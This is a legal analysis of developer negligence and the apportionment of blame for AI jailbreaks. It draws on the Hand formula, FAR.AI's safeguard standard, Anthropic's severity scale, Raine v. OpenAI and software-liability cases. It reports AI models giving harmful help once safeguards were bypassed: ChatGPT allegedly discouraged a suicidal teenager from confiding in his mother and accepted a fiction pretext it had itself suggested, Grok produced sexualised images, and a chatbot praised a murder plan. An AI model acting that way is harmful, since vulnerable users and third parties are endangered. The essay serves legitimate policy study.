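### The Learned Hand test

The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless to leave it unattended.

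Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He wrote that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbor. He also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden includes the attendant's need to go ashore sometimes. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

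P × L is the expected loss, meaning the average loss if the same situation came up many times. Since a precaution rarely removes the whole risk, the usual practice is to compare its cost with the part of the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose a model has a 4% chance each year of helping someone cause a $100 million harm. A filter costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. This would prevent an expected loss of 3% × $100 million = $3 million a year, more than the filter costs, so leaving it out is negligent. An extra layer of monitoring would cost another $5 million a year and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an expected loss of only $500,000 a year, so leaving it out is not negligent.

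A developer that installs the filter and skips the monitoring still leaves an expected loss of $1 million a year. If the harm happens, the developer has not been negligent, and the victims bear the loss unless another rule shifts it.

The result depends on which precaution one considers. The filter and the monitoring together cost $7 million and prevent $3.5 million in harm, so a developer could truthfully say that full protection is not worth its cost, but that does not excuse leaving out the filter. A victim who sues therefore has a better case if they name a particular missing safeguard than if they complain that the model was insecure.

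The result also depends on the size of the harm. If the possible loss were more than $1 billion, the monitoring would be worth its $5 million cost. For a harm as large as a biological attack, the test can require a developer to strengthen safeguards that already take an expert weeks to beat.

### How effort bears on the test

The attacker's effort is evidence about P, the probability of harm, because fewer people have the skill and patience for a long attack. It is also evidence about B, the burden on the developer, but not about L, the severity of the harm. Timm and colleagues argue that a company can easily patch the weaknesses that a cheap automated search finds, since it could have run the same search itself. So a jailbreak that takes little effort suggests a high P and a low B, the combination that makes an omission negligent.

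The effort an attacker needs is also a fair sign of how much a developer has invested in safeguards. Davies, whose team has broken every leading model it tested, says dedicated engineering has made the attacks much harder.

But the effort in one incident may be misleading. An attacker who took six months may have been unskilled or unlucky, and a more skilled one might have needed a day. The probability of harm also depends on what attackers stand to gain. A cost of $14,200 would put off nearly every prankster but not a gang that expects to extort millions.

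### A minimum built from rivals' defences

Courts rarely have reliable figures for P, L and B. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard, is simpler to apply. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the types it covers can reliably get working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It covers the 67 techniques behind FAR.AI's tests and their more than 100 million combinations.

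A developer can meet the standard with defences that others have described publicly and already run in their products. Timm and colleagues recommend several, including separate filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal signals. They present the standard as a minimum. A model that fails it lacks state-of-the-art protection, but passing does not show that a model is secure.

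An older case about tugboats supports this approach. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) considered two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, but the tugs had no working receivers, and only one towing company supplied its tugs with them. Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. When some have thought a device necessary, he wrote, the others are "too slack".

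By this reasoning, a developer cannot defend a weak safeguard by pointing out that its competitors' are also weak. Custom is still useful evidence, and Hand sometimes gave it more weight. In the *Anna C* case he left open whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that harbor custom might settle the question.

The comparison with radios has limits because a receiver was cheap and reliable, and an owner could just buy one. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement. A small company that released its first model last month therefore has a better excuse for weak safeguards than Google, which has had the time and money to catch up.

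Meeting the standard doesn't prove that a developer was careful, either. Version 1.0 covers only fixed attacks and leaves adaptive ones for later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July test, but a universal jailbreak got the same model to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The standard also leaves out fraud, manipulation and self-harm, so it wouldn't help decide the Raine family's case.

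FAR.AI has an interest in the standard too. Adam Gleave, who runs it, writes that it tests unreleased models for many leading developers, so it may work with companies it ranks. It would also gain influence if courts or regulators adopted its test. These are reasons for other groups to repeat the results, though the standard is easier to check than most because Timm and colleagues explain their method in detail.

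### A scale for severity

Anthropic published a different measure in July 2026, a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives even experts help that they could not get elsewhere | Existing tools give the same help |
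| Breadth | Works for many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first or second try, with little skill | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a rating of 0. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

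Only the last two axes concern the attacker's effort, and the first can override both. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak rates as severe in 2021 but 0 today because other tools have caught up, and it would still rate 0 even if anyone could use it in seconds.

The scale therefore measures danger, which is only part of what makes a developer negligent. Two companies with equally weak filters could get different ratings because one has a more capable model. A company's rating could also improve because its rivals were careless. If attackers can easily get the same help by jailbreaking a rival's model, jailbreaking the better-protected one adds little. That is relevant to the expected loss, but if five companies could each excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to the other four, none of them would have to fix anything.

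Anthropic had an interest in making capability gain decisive. It published the draft scale soon after the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic argued in its defence that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one (it describes the tests in its account of Fable 5's return). Such a jailbreak would probably rate 0 on the draft scale. Capability gain is still a sensible axis, because help that everyone already has does little harm. Anthropic also drafted the scale with other companies, including Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak.

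Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale, but object that developers grade the jailbreaks reported to them, often by criteria that outsiders cannot see. Developers like to claim that their models withstand testing, so they have a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor. The two want an independent body to do the grading. The idea of a shared scale has since spread. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in November that resembles the one security teams use for software flaws.

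### Finding a jailbreak and reusing it

A jailbreak that took months to find can be copied in seconds. FAR.AI's dollar figures measure the cost of finding one. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that experts needed months to find scores zero for discoverability while it stays secret and gets the maximum score once someone posts it online. The safeguard has not changed, and the developer may have built it carefully. Once the jailbreak is public, whether the developer is being careful depends on how quickly it responds.

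The Hand test also applies to delays in fixing a jailbreak. If a posted jailbreak creates a 0.1% chance each day of a $100 million harm, the expected loss is $100,000 a day. Closing it in two days instead of 14 prevents an expected loss of $1.2 million, so a developer that refuses to spend $500,000 on an emergency fix is negligent. The developer may deserve a good deal of blame for leaving the weakness open, even if it deserves none for the original weakness.

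There is little agreement on how quickly a developer should fix a reported jailbreak. After the report on Fable 5, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The model was offline for most of that period. Anthropic has since promised to start on preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

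Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work. They disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. How long a fix takes depends partly on how much it has to cover. Timm and colleagues expect companies to block the exact wording of jailbreaks that circulate widely, but attackers can adapt the underlying idea. DeepSeek had not even blocked the exact wording, which is much harder to excuse than missing a new variation.

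Developers need to know about a jailbreak to fix it, but some make reporting difficult. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the maker of Grok, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore such reports because a written record could help someone sue them. Courts could remove the advantage of ignoring reports by counting a company's delay in fixing a jailbreak from the day the report arrives, whether or not anyone there reads it.

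### What strict filters cost other people

In the worked example, the filter cost its developer $2 million a year. Filters also waste users' time when they block harmless requests, and a fair test has to include that loss. Suppose the model receives a billion requests a month and the filter refuses 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its latest classifiers. That makes 6 million refusals a year. If nearly all of those users were innocent and each lost 50 cents' worth of time, the filter would cost another $3 million. The total of $5 million would exceed the $3 million of harm the filter prevents, so leaving the filter out would no longer be negligent.

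A developer can lower this cost without removing the filter. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. If a similar arrangement cut the loss per refusal from 50 cents to 10, the filter would cost $2.6 million in total, and leaving it out would be negligent again.

Developers can also relax filters for people they have checked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models block most cybersecurity work, but security professionals can apply for three levels of access with less blocking. In biology, Anthropic started with a strict filter and later narrowed it, and its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the filter now blocks far fewer harmless requests than at launch. A filter that blocks too many harmless requests to be required one year may therefore become a reasonable precaution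 the next.

Adding up these costs is itself controversial. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the California Law Review, objects to comparing totals. It proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. On that view, millions of 50-cent annoyances might not outweigh a grave risk to one person. This may change little for a cyberattack, because the risk is also spread over many possible victims. It could matter more for a teenager in crisis, who faces a much higher risk than other users.

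### Weak fields and hindsight

An average can hide a dangerous weakness. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 average at least $2,900 across the five fields, but the cost is about $200 or less in four of them. The average is high only because every attack in biology failed. The Hand test weighs the burden of each missing safeguard against the harm it would have prevented, so a developer can't answer a cyberattack victim's claim by pointing to strong protection in biology.

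Judges and juries also consider a safeguard after it has failed, when a 1% risk can look like a certainty and an attack that took months to invent can look obvious once someone has explained it. The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the harm. In the tugboat case, four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon after a milder forecast than the one the two tugs missed. Hand valued this evidence because impartial experts had formed their opinion at the time, in the same circumstances. Test results from before an attack can also protect against hindsight in a jailbreak case, especially if they show how long skilled testers needed to get past the safeguard and what rival companies were already doing.

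A careless developer may also escape liability because the attacker was unusually determined. Hand held the tugs liable because with working radios they would have received the forecast, and the master of one testified that he would then have taken shelter. A victim of a jailbreak must likewise show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented the harm. This is easy if the attacker pasted in one public prompt and would have given up at the first refusal. It is harder if the attacker worked for months and might have beaten the safeguard too.

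## How blame divides between user and developer

Sometimes a safeguard that the developer left out would clearly have stopped the attack. In that case the developer was careless, and the user did something worse. Asking how much of the blame belongs to each assumes there is a fixed amount to divide.

### Whether blame is a fixed quantity

On one view, blame is a fixed total, so the more the user bears, the less the developer bears. Companies rely on this view when they answer complaints about their safeguards by pointing to the criminal who broke them.

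In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), Michael Zimmerman argued that how responsible people are for an outcome depends on what they did, what they knew and how they were connected to the result, not on how many others are also responsible. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided the "pie fallacy". Suppose a gunman shoots a man dead, and then suppose that a second gunman, unknown to the first, had also fired a bullet that arrived at the same moment and would have been enough to kill. The first gunman would have done exactly what he did before, so it would be strange if the second gunman's presence halved his responsibility.

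The pie model, which divides a fixed amount of blame among those responsible, also gives strange results for jailbreaks. Suppose two developers skip the same filter, knowing the same risk. A terrorist jailbreaks one model, a bored student jailbreaks the other, and each uses it to shut down a hospital. Under the pie model, the first developer is less to blame because the terrorist takes a larger share, even though both developers made the same choice with the same result.

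On the rival model, the user and the developer can both be fully to blame. This doesn't equate a careless company with a terrorist, because people can be fully responsible for the same death and still deserve very different reactions. The terrorist deserves far harsher censure because he aimed at the harm and the developer only risked it, but that doesn't make the developer's carelessness any less serious.

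Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about cases in which neither person's act would have been enough to cause the harm alone. Suppose the victim is so tough that he dies only because both bullets hit him. Zimmerman holds that each gunman is still as responsible as a lone killer. Every fatal shot depends on circumstances, such as there being no wall in the way, and he sees no reason to treat the second bullet differently. Kaiserman replies that a missing wall is only background, whereas the second bullet is a cause. Each gunman therefore contributed to the death without fully causing it, and is somewhat less responsible than a lone killer. This reduction doesn't depend on the second gunman's guilt, since the first would be just as responsible if the other gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off.

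A jailbreak resembles the case of the tough victim, because neither the model nor the attack would have done the damage alone. Whether this reduces the developer's responsibility depends on whether the user counts as a second cause or as background. Kaiserman counts whatever is normal as background, and "normal" can mean either common or proper. Someone who leaves a paddock gate open is fully responsible if a neighbour gets hurt chasing the escaped horse, because neighbours normally chase escaped horses. Every developer knows that jailbreakers are common, but the dangerous ones act improperly, so whether they count as background depends on which sense of "normal" applies.

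A safeguard's purpose is a good reason to count the users it is meant to stop as background to the harm. A developer that leaves out a filter meant for such users cannot treat them as a surprising extra cause, just as the decorator in *Stansbie v Troman*, who left the house unlocked, could not treat the thief as one. The argument is weaker when an unusually skilled attacker gets past a careful developer's good filter.

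### When the user is innocent

Prompt injection adds an innocent user, such as the office worker whose assistant leaked files because of a stranger's hidden instruction. On the pie model, the worker gets none of the blame and the stranger gets nearly all of it. Finding the stranger later wouldn't change how careless the developer had been, so the developer shouldn't take on the stranger's share if the police never find them, tempting as that may be. On the other model, the developer is to blame only for its own choices, whether or not anyone finds the stranger.

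The same goes for the deployer. If both companies took reasonable care, neither is to blame, however innocent the worker was. But the worker's innocence does mean that the companies also owe the worker an explanation. Some workers are not entirely innocent, for instance if they connected the assistant to client files against their employer's rules.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists prompt injection among the ways an AI agent might commit a crime for which no one is responsible. That goes too far, because the person who hid the instruction intended the crime. English law already convicts people who commit crimes through an "innocent agent", such as a courier who does not know what is in the parcel, and it would be odd to treat someone who uses software more leniently. Krook's worry has more force when no one has interfered and the agent turns a lawful instruction into a crime.

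### Dividing the money

Two people can both be fully to blame for a harm, but the law has to divide the loss between them, because if each paid for all of it the victim would receive twice what was lost. In most American states a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and a further rule determines what happens when one of them cannot pay.

Suppose a user jailbreaks a model and injures someone. The victim has $1 million in economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $1 million in non-economic losses, such as pain. The jury finds the user, who has no money, 80% at fault and the developer 20% at fault.

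| Rule | Developer pays | Victim never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $2,000,000 | nothing |
| Separate shares | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $2 million from either party. The developer may then claim the user's share back from the user, but that claim is worthless here. With separate shares, the developer owes only its 20%, or $400,000. California's Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, combines the two rules. Under it, the developer owes all of the $1 million economic loss and 20% of the $1 million non-economic loss, for a total of $1.2 million.

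When the user has no money, either the developer pays for all the harm or the victim, who did nothing wrong, bears part of the loss. Joint and several liability makes the developer pay, which may seem unfair if it had only 20% of the fault. A stronger objection is that a developer with 1% of the fault could also have to pay for everything, which encourages people to sue whoever is rich. Many US states have cut back joint and several liability since the 1980s for this reason. European Union rules on defective products favour the victim by not letting a maker pay less because a third party helped cause the damage.

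The percentages are also unreliable, because there is no common unit for measuring malice and carelessness. A jury that hears about a vicious attack may assign the attacker 95% of the blame. If each party owes just its own share, the developer in the example would owe only $100,000. The developer would therefore owe less when the attacker was worse, even though the safeguard was meant to stop the worst attackers.

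Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), someone who is liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as their own. A developer liable for leaving out a filter against cyberattacks would owe the victim of one the whole $2 million, even in a state that otherwise divides liability into separate shares. Because the risk must be specific, the rule fits a developer that lists cyberattacks among the uses it guards against, but hardly fits one whose model gave an ordinary answer that a criminal happened to find useful.

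States differ over whether to follow this approach. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a man in a Wal-Mart parking lot, and Florida's Supreme Court refused to let the negligent defendants reduce what they owed by assigning fault to the gunman. Florida's legislature reversed this in 2023 for those who own or run property, but it is unclear whether a software company could also assign fault to an attacker. That could matter a great deal in the widow Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting, if the suit survives the motion to dismiss that Law360 reported.

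California reached the opposite result in *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), which arose from an attack in a bar's parking lot. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim. An appeal court held that the bar owed only its own share of the non-economic loss, even though its fault was failing to prevent such an attack. A victim of a jailbreak who sues in California should therefore expect the $1.2 million in the middle row, not the full $2 million.

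If the user is also the victim, the developer would pay $400,000 under each of the three rules, given the same losses and percentages, because each rule subtracts the victim's own share first. In Florida and many other states, a victim who is more than half at fault cannot recover anything for negligence. So developers gain most from blaming the user when the user is the victim or the user's family is suing.

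### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over a failure to warn, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The fifth is for unfair business practices. The sixth, for wrongful death, concerns the parents' own loss, and the seventh covers claims Adam could have brought himself. The family is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to order better safeguards for minors.

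According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his anxiety. By April 2025 he was sending it more than 300 chats a day. The family says ChatGPT discussed suicide with him in detail, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

The family blames OpenAI's decisions about the safeguards. In 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring also flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and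 ChatGPT had recorded his age as 16. If these figures are right, OpenAI's systems had enough information to recognise that a child was in danger.

OpenAI answered in November 2025. Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that Adam had shown signs of risk for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot that people around him ignored his cries for help. It also argued that any harm resulted from his misuse or unauthorised use of the product. Its terms of use barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

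The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". This is a strong reply to the argument from the terms of use. A company that forbids children to use its product without permission has foreseen that some will, and a minor in California can usually back out of a contract anyway. Misuse is a recognised defence to a product claim, but California's standard jury instructions require it to be so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it is sadly ordinary for a depressed teenager to talk to a chatbot about suicide.

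OpenAI's argument about causation is harder to answer. Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and the family must persuade a jury that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT referred him to help at least 100 times, which supports its case, though the family says that ChatGPT usually continued the same conversation afterward.

By then seven similar cases had reached the California courts, and their plaintiffs asked for a single judge to manage all the cases. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, a ChatGPT user. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February 2026. It covered twelve cases and halted them all, including the Raines' suit, which was filed first, until a trial judge was in place. According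 to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind the suits, the court found that the cases raise common questions of law and fact.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the same organisation filed four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the group. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published in The San Francisco Focal on 1 December, reports 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, all still pending. One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, whose father alleges that ChatGPT brought up dark philosophical ideas unprompted. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to defend itself by arguing that the boy broke its safeguards.

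The judge will have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict product liability applies only to products. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings. Character.AI, another chatbot company, made the same argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but the Florida judge treated its chatbot as a product for the claims about specific design features. California courts have split on whether social media platforms are products. If the judge decides ChatGPT is a service, the families would still have their negligence claims, but would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

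### A minor who gets past a warning

OpenAI says that Adam got round its safeguards, and the complaint describes one occasion when he did. ChatGPT had declined a question and given him details of crisis services. He replied that he was asking for a fictional character, and it answered. The family says ChatGPT had told him shortly before that it could help if he was asking as a writer. If that is accurate, he needed little effort to get round the safeguards, because ChatGPT had suggested how.

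There is a case for blaming the 16-year-old, who lied to get an answer he knew he was not meant to have and was old enough to understand what a lie is. But refusals differ in whom they protect. When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, it protects other people from the user, and a user who gets past the refusal wrongs them. When it refuses to discuss methods of suicide, it protects the user. The people most likely to try to get past that refusal are those in most danger, and they wrong nobody else by succeeding. A child who climbs the fence around a swimming pool also breaks a rule, but the fence is there to protect children who might try to get in.

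Courts have applied this reasoning to hospitals. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient who had been admitted after an overdose jumped from a window and was seriously injured. New Jersey's Supreme Court would not let the hospital blame her, because it had a duty to protect her from harming herself. OpenAI can fairly object that a hospital has custody of a few patients at a time, while OpenAI had custody of none of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. It can also object that novelists do ask such questions.

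The objection would be stronger if ChatGPT had received only one message from Adam, since a model cannot distinguish a novelist from a teenager in crisis on that basis alone. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT had his age and months of messages in which he said plainly that he wanted to die. His excuse was convincing only if this information was ignored. California law also judges a child by what a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience would do, which allows for distress and immaturity.

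Adam is therefore better described as the person the safeguard was meant to protect than as a wrongdoer, and a jury that agreed would assign him little or none of the fault. The family would still have to prove that the safeguard was badly designed and that a better one would have changed the outcome.

### How much the user had to add

Developers often describe their models as general-purpose tools, like a word processor, and say that users are responsible for what they do with them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, and David Widder, who studies how software developers think about responsibility, regard this as an excuse. People can use a word processor to write a ransom note or a birthday card because its maker never decided what they should write. A chatbot's developer does make such decisions when it trains the model to refuse some requests and answer others, and it usually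 runs the model on its own computers each time somebody uses it.

The excuse is partly true, since restricting a model with many good uses sacrifices more of them. But a developer that chooses to offer a wide range of uses also chooses the wide range of misuses that comes with it, so it cannot take credit for medical discoveries while denying responsibility for fraud.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when asked for them. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the answers, since their prompts produced them. In November 2025, a court in Munich held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple and the lyrics came from the model, which OpenAI had trained on them.

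The decision was open to appeal and concerned copyright, so it is not binding in injury cases. But it offers a sensible way to compare contributions, by asking how much of the harmful result the user supplied. Someone who spends weeks working out how to disguise a request supplies much more than someone who types one plain request, although the dangerous knowledge may still come entirely from the model.

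The scandal over Grok's images is one of the simpler cases. From late December 2025, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

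Elon Musk, whose company xAI runs both Grok and X, warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. They deserved to, but xAI was no less to blame. A company can blame a user for defeating its safeguards only if it had some, and most of these requests needed no trick. xAI could also control what Grok produced. Within days it limited the image feature to paying subscribers, and soon afterwards it announced that it would block such edits of real people. By then regulators in several countries, including Britain, had begun investigations.

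### Pursuing the people who break safeguards

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to reach the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft hosts, built software to get past its filters, and sold access to others. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft accused the group of computer fraud and racketeering, among other things, and won an order that let it seize a website. In February 2025 it named four people, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

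If the allegations are true, this group deserves nearly all of the attention that Microsoft gave it. But Microsoft sued for its own losses. The people in the images would have to bring their own claims, probably against defendants in countries where an American judgment is hard to enforce. They might instead ask whether Microsoft should have noticed the stolen credentials sooner, and Microsoft's success against the group would not settle that question.

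Prosecutors can already charge a user who commits a crime with a model's help. In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a man of making malicious software that he had pieced together from several chatbots' answers. It is less clear whether getting past a safeguard is itself a crime if the user has paid for the account and attacks nobody.

Krook proposes new offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI's guardrails. These could help the police act before an attack, but "knowingly" is too broad. Safety researchers routinely bypass guardrails, and Adam Raine arguably did so too. The offences would need to require an intention to harm somebody else, and would then overlap heavily with existing law on attempts and conspiracy. Krook would also make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Prompt injection is fast becoming common knowledge, so the office worker whose assistant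 followed instructions in a stranger's email could become a defendant.

In criminal law, one person's guilt does not reduce another's. In England, a person who helps or encourages a crime can receive the same sentence as the person who commits it. Krook cites a case in which the judges thought that the words "oh goody" could be enough encouragement. But the helper must intend to assist or encourage. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow in 2021 after telling a chatbot on the Replika app about his plan. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". A friend who had written that might have gone to prison too. But the law does not treat software as having intentions, and nobody at the company had meant to encourage Chail, so only he was punished.

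## Liability for software vulnerabilities as a precedent

Ordinary software also ships with flaws that criminals exploit, and nobody expects its makers to remove them all. In the United States, software makers have seldom paid for the damage. Courts there relied mainly on rules about contracts and financial loss, not on the idea that flaws are unavoidable. Those rules fit jailbreaks much less well, so the precedent helps AI developers less than it seems to.

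### Why American software makers seldom pay

A bug is an error that makes a program misbehave, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to read, alter or block access to data. According to Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025), tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, imposes essentially no liability on software makers for purely financial harm from bugs, including vulnerabilities.

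One reason is the licence that customers accept before they use a program. It usually disclaims any promise that the program works and limits what the customer can claim. In *M. A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor used a program that produced a bid about $1.95 million too low. The maker already knew about the bug, but Washington's Supreme Court still held the contractor to the licence, which limited any claim to the price of the software. Musser notes that courts routinely enforce such terms, even when customers had no chance to negotiate them.

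Customers who sue in negligence instead face the economic loss rule, under which someone who carelessly causes a purely financial loss, without injuring anyone or damaging property, usually owes nothing. Between strangers, the rule prevents one mistake from producing unlimited claims. Log4Shell, the flaw that Anthropic's severity scale uses as an example, shows how large those claims could be, since a single US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. The rule also applies between buyers and sellers, on the reasoning that they should settle in their contract who bears the risk.

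States apply the rule differently. After hackers stole customer data from the retailer Target, a federal court examined the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not clearly bar the claims in six. The rule also does not bar claims over software that injures people. Although no maker can promise perfect code, courts have allowed claims over a flaw that made a heart monitor burn a patient's heart and over a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection.

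A software maker can also blame the hacker. Musser lists cases in which criminals misused a product and courts refused to call it defective, including hollow-point bullets that a mass shooter used, fertiliser that terrorists made into a bomb, and Tylenol capsules that somebody poisoned. Courts sometimes make exceptions. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), Georgia's Supreme Court let a claim go ahead over a filter that displayed the user's speed, because the design allegedly encouraged dangerous driving.

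The bullets and the fertiliser had no safeguards against criminal use, whereas a model's refusals exist partly to prevent it. The Tylenol case is a better comparison. The manufacturer had sealed the package in three ways, and the court found this was good enough. That ruling helps an AI developer whose safeguards are as strong as anyone's, but not one that left out a safeguard its competitors use.

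Victims who get past these obstacles must still show that the code was unreasonably bad. Musser cites research in which the typical vulnerability went undiscovered for several years, so a vulnerability alone is weak evidence that the developer was careless. Security specialists add that a practice that looks clearly bad may be reasonable where an attack is unlikely.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks courts can handle this difficulty. In *On Software Liabilities* (2024), he points out that no restaurant can remove every risk of food poisoning, yet nobody concludes that restaurants should never be responsible for it. He would divide the loss among the software's maker, the attacker, whoever wrote the attacker's tools and the network's owner, who in practice bears all of it.

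### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The most closely watched software case arose from a faulty update, not an attack. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Musser puts the losses at about $10 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October.

Delta says CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer first. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that this, if true, could amount to gross negligence, a much more serious failing than ordinary carelessness. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed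 the claims Delta had lost, including fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. Delta also kept a claim of computer trespass, over an alleged unauthorised way into its systems.

The contract may matter more than the number of surviving claims. Courts often refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, which helps explain why Delta alleges it. But the contract and Georgia law cap the damages, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike said in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the annual report it filed in March 2026, that the two sides were still gathering evidence. The press had reported no later ruling by early December.

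Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so its licence terms could not bind them, but they fared worse than Delta. A federal court in Texas dismissed their negligence suit in June 2025 because federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services. CrowdStrike quoted the court as saying it made no difference that the passengers had sued a company other than the airline. Their appeal was pending in March 2026. Some of Delta's customers are also suing the airline, and Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that a judge has let part of that case continue.

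One simple test might have caught the mistake that caused the CrowdStrike outage. The company recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, net of insurance. That is less than 2% of the estimated losses, so customers, their insurers and the public have borne nearly all of the cost.

### Regulators and the companies that run software

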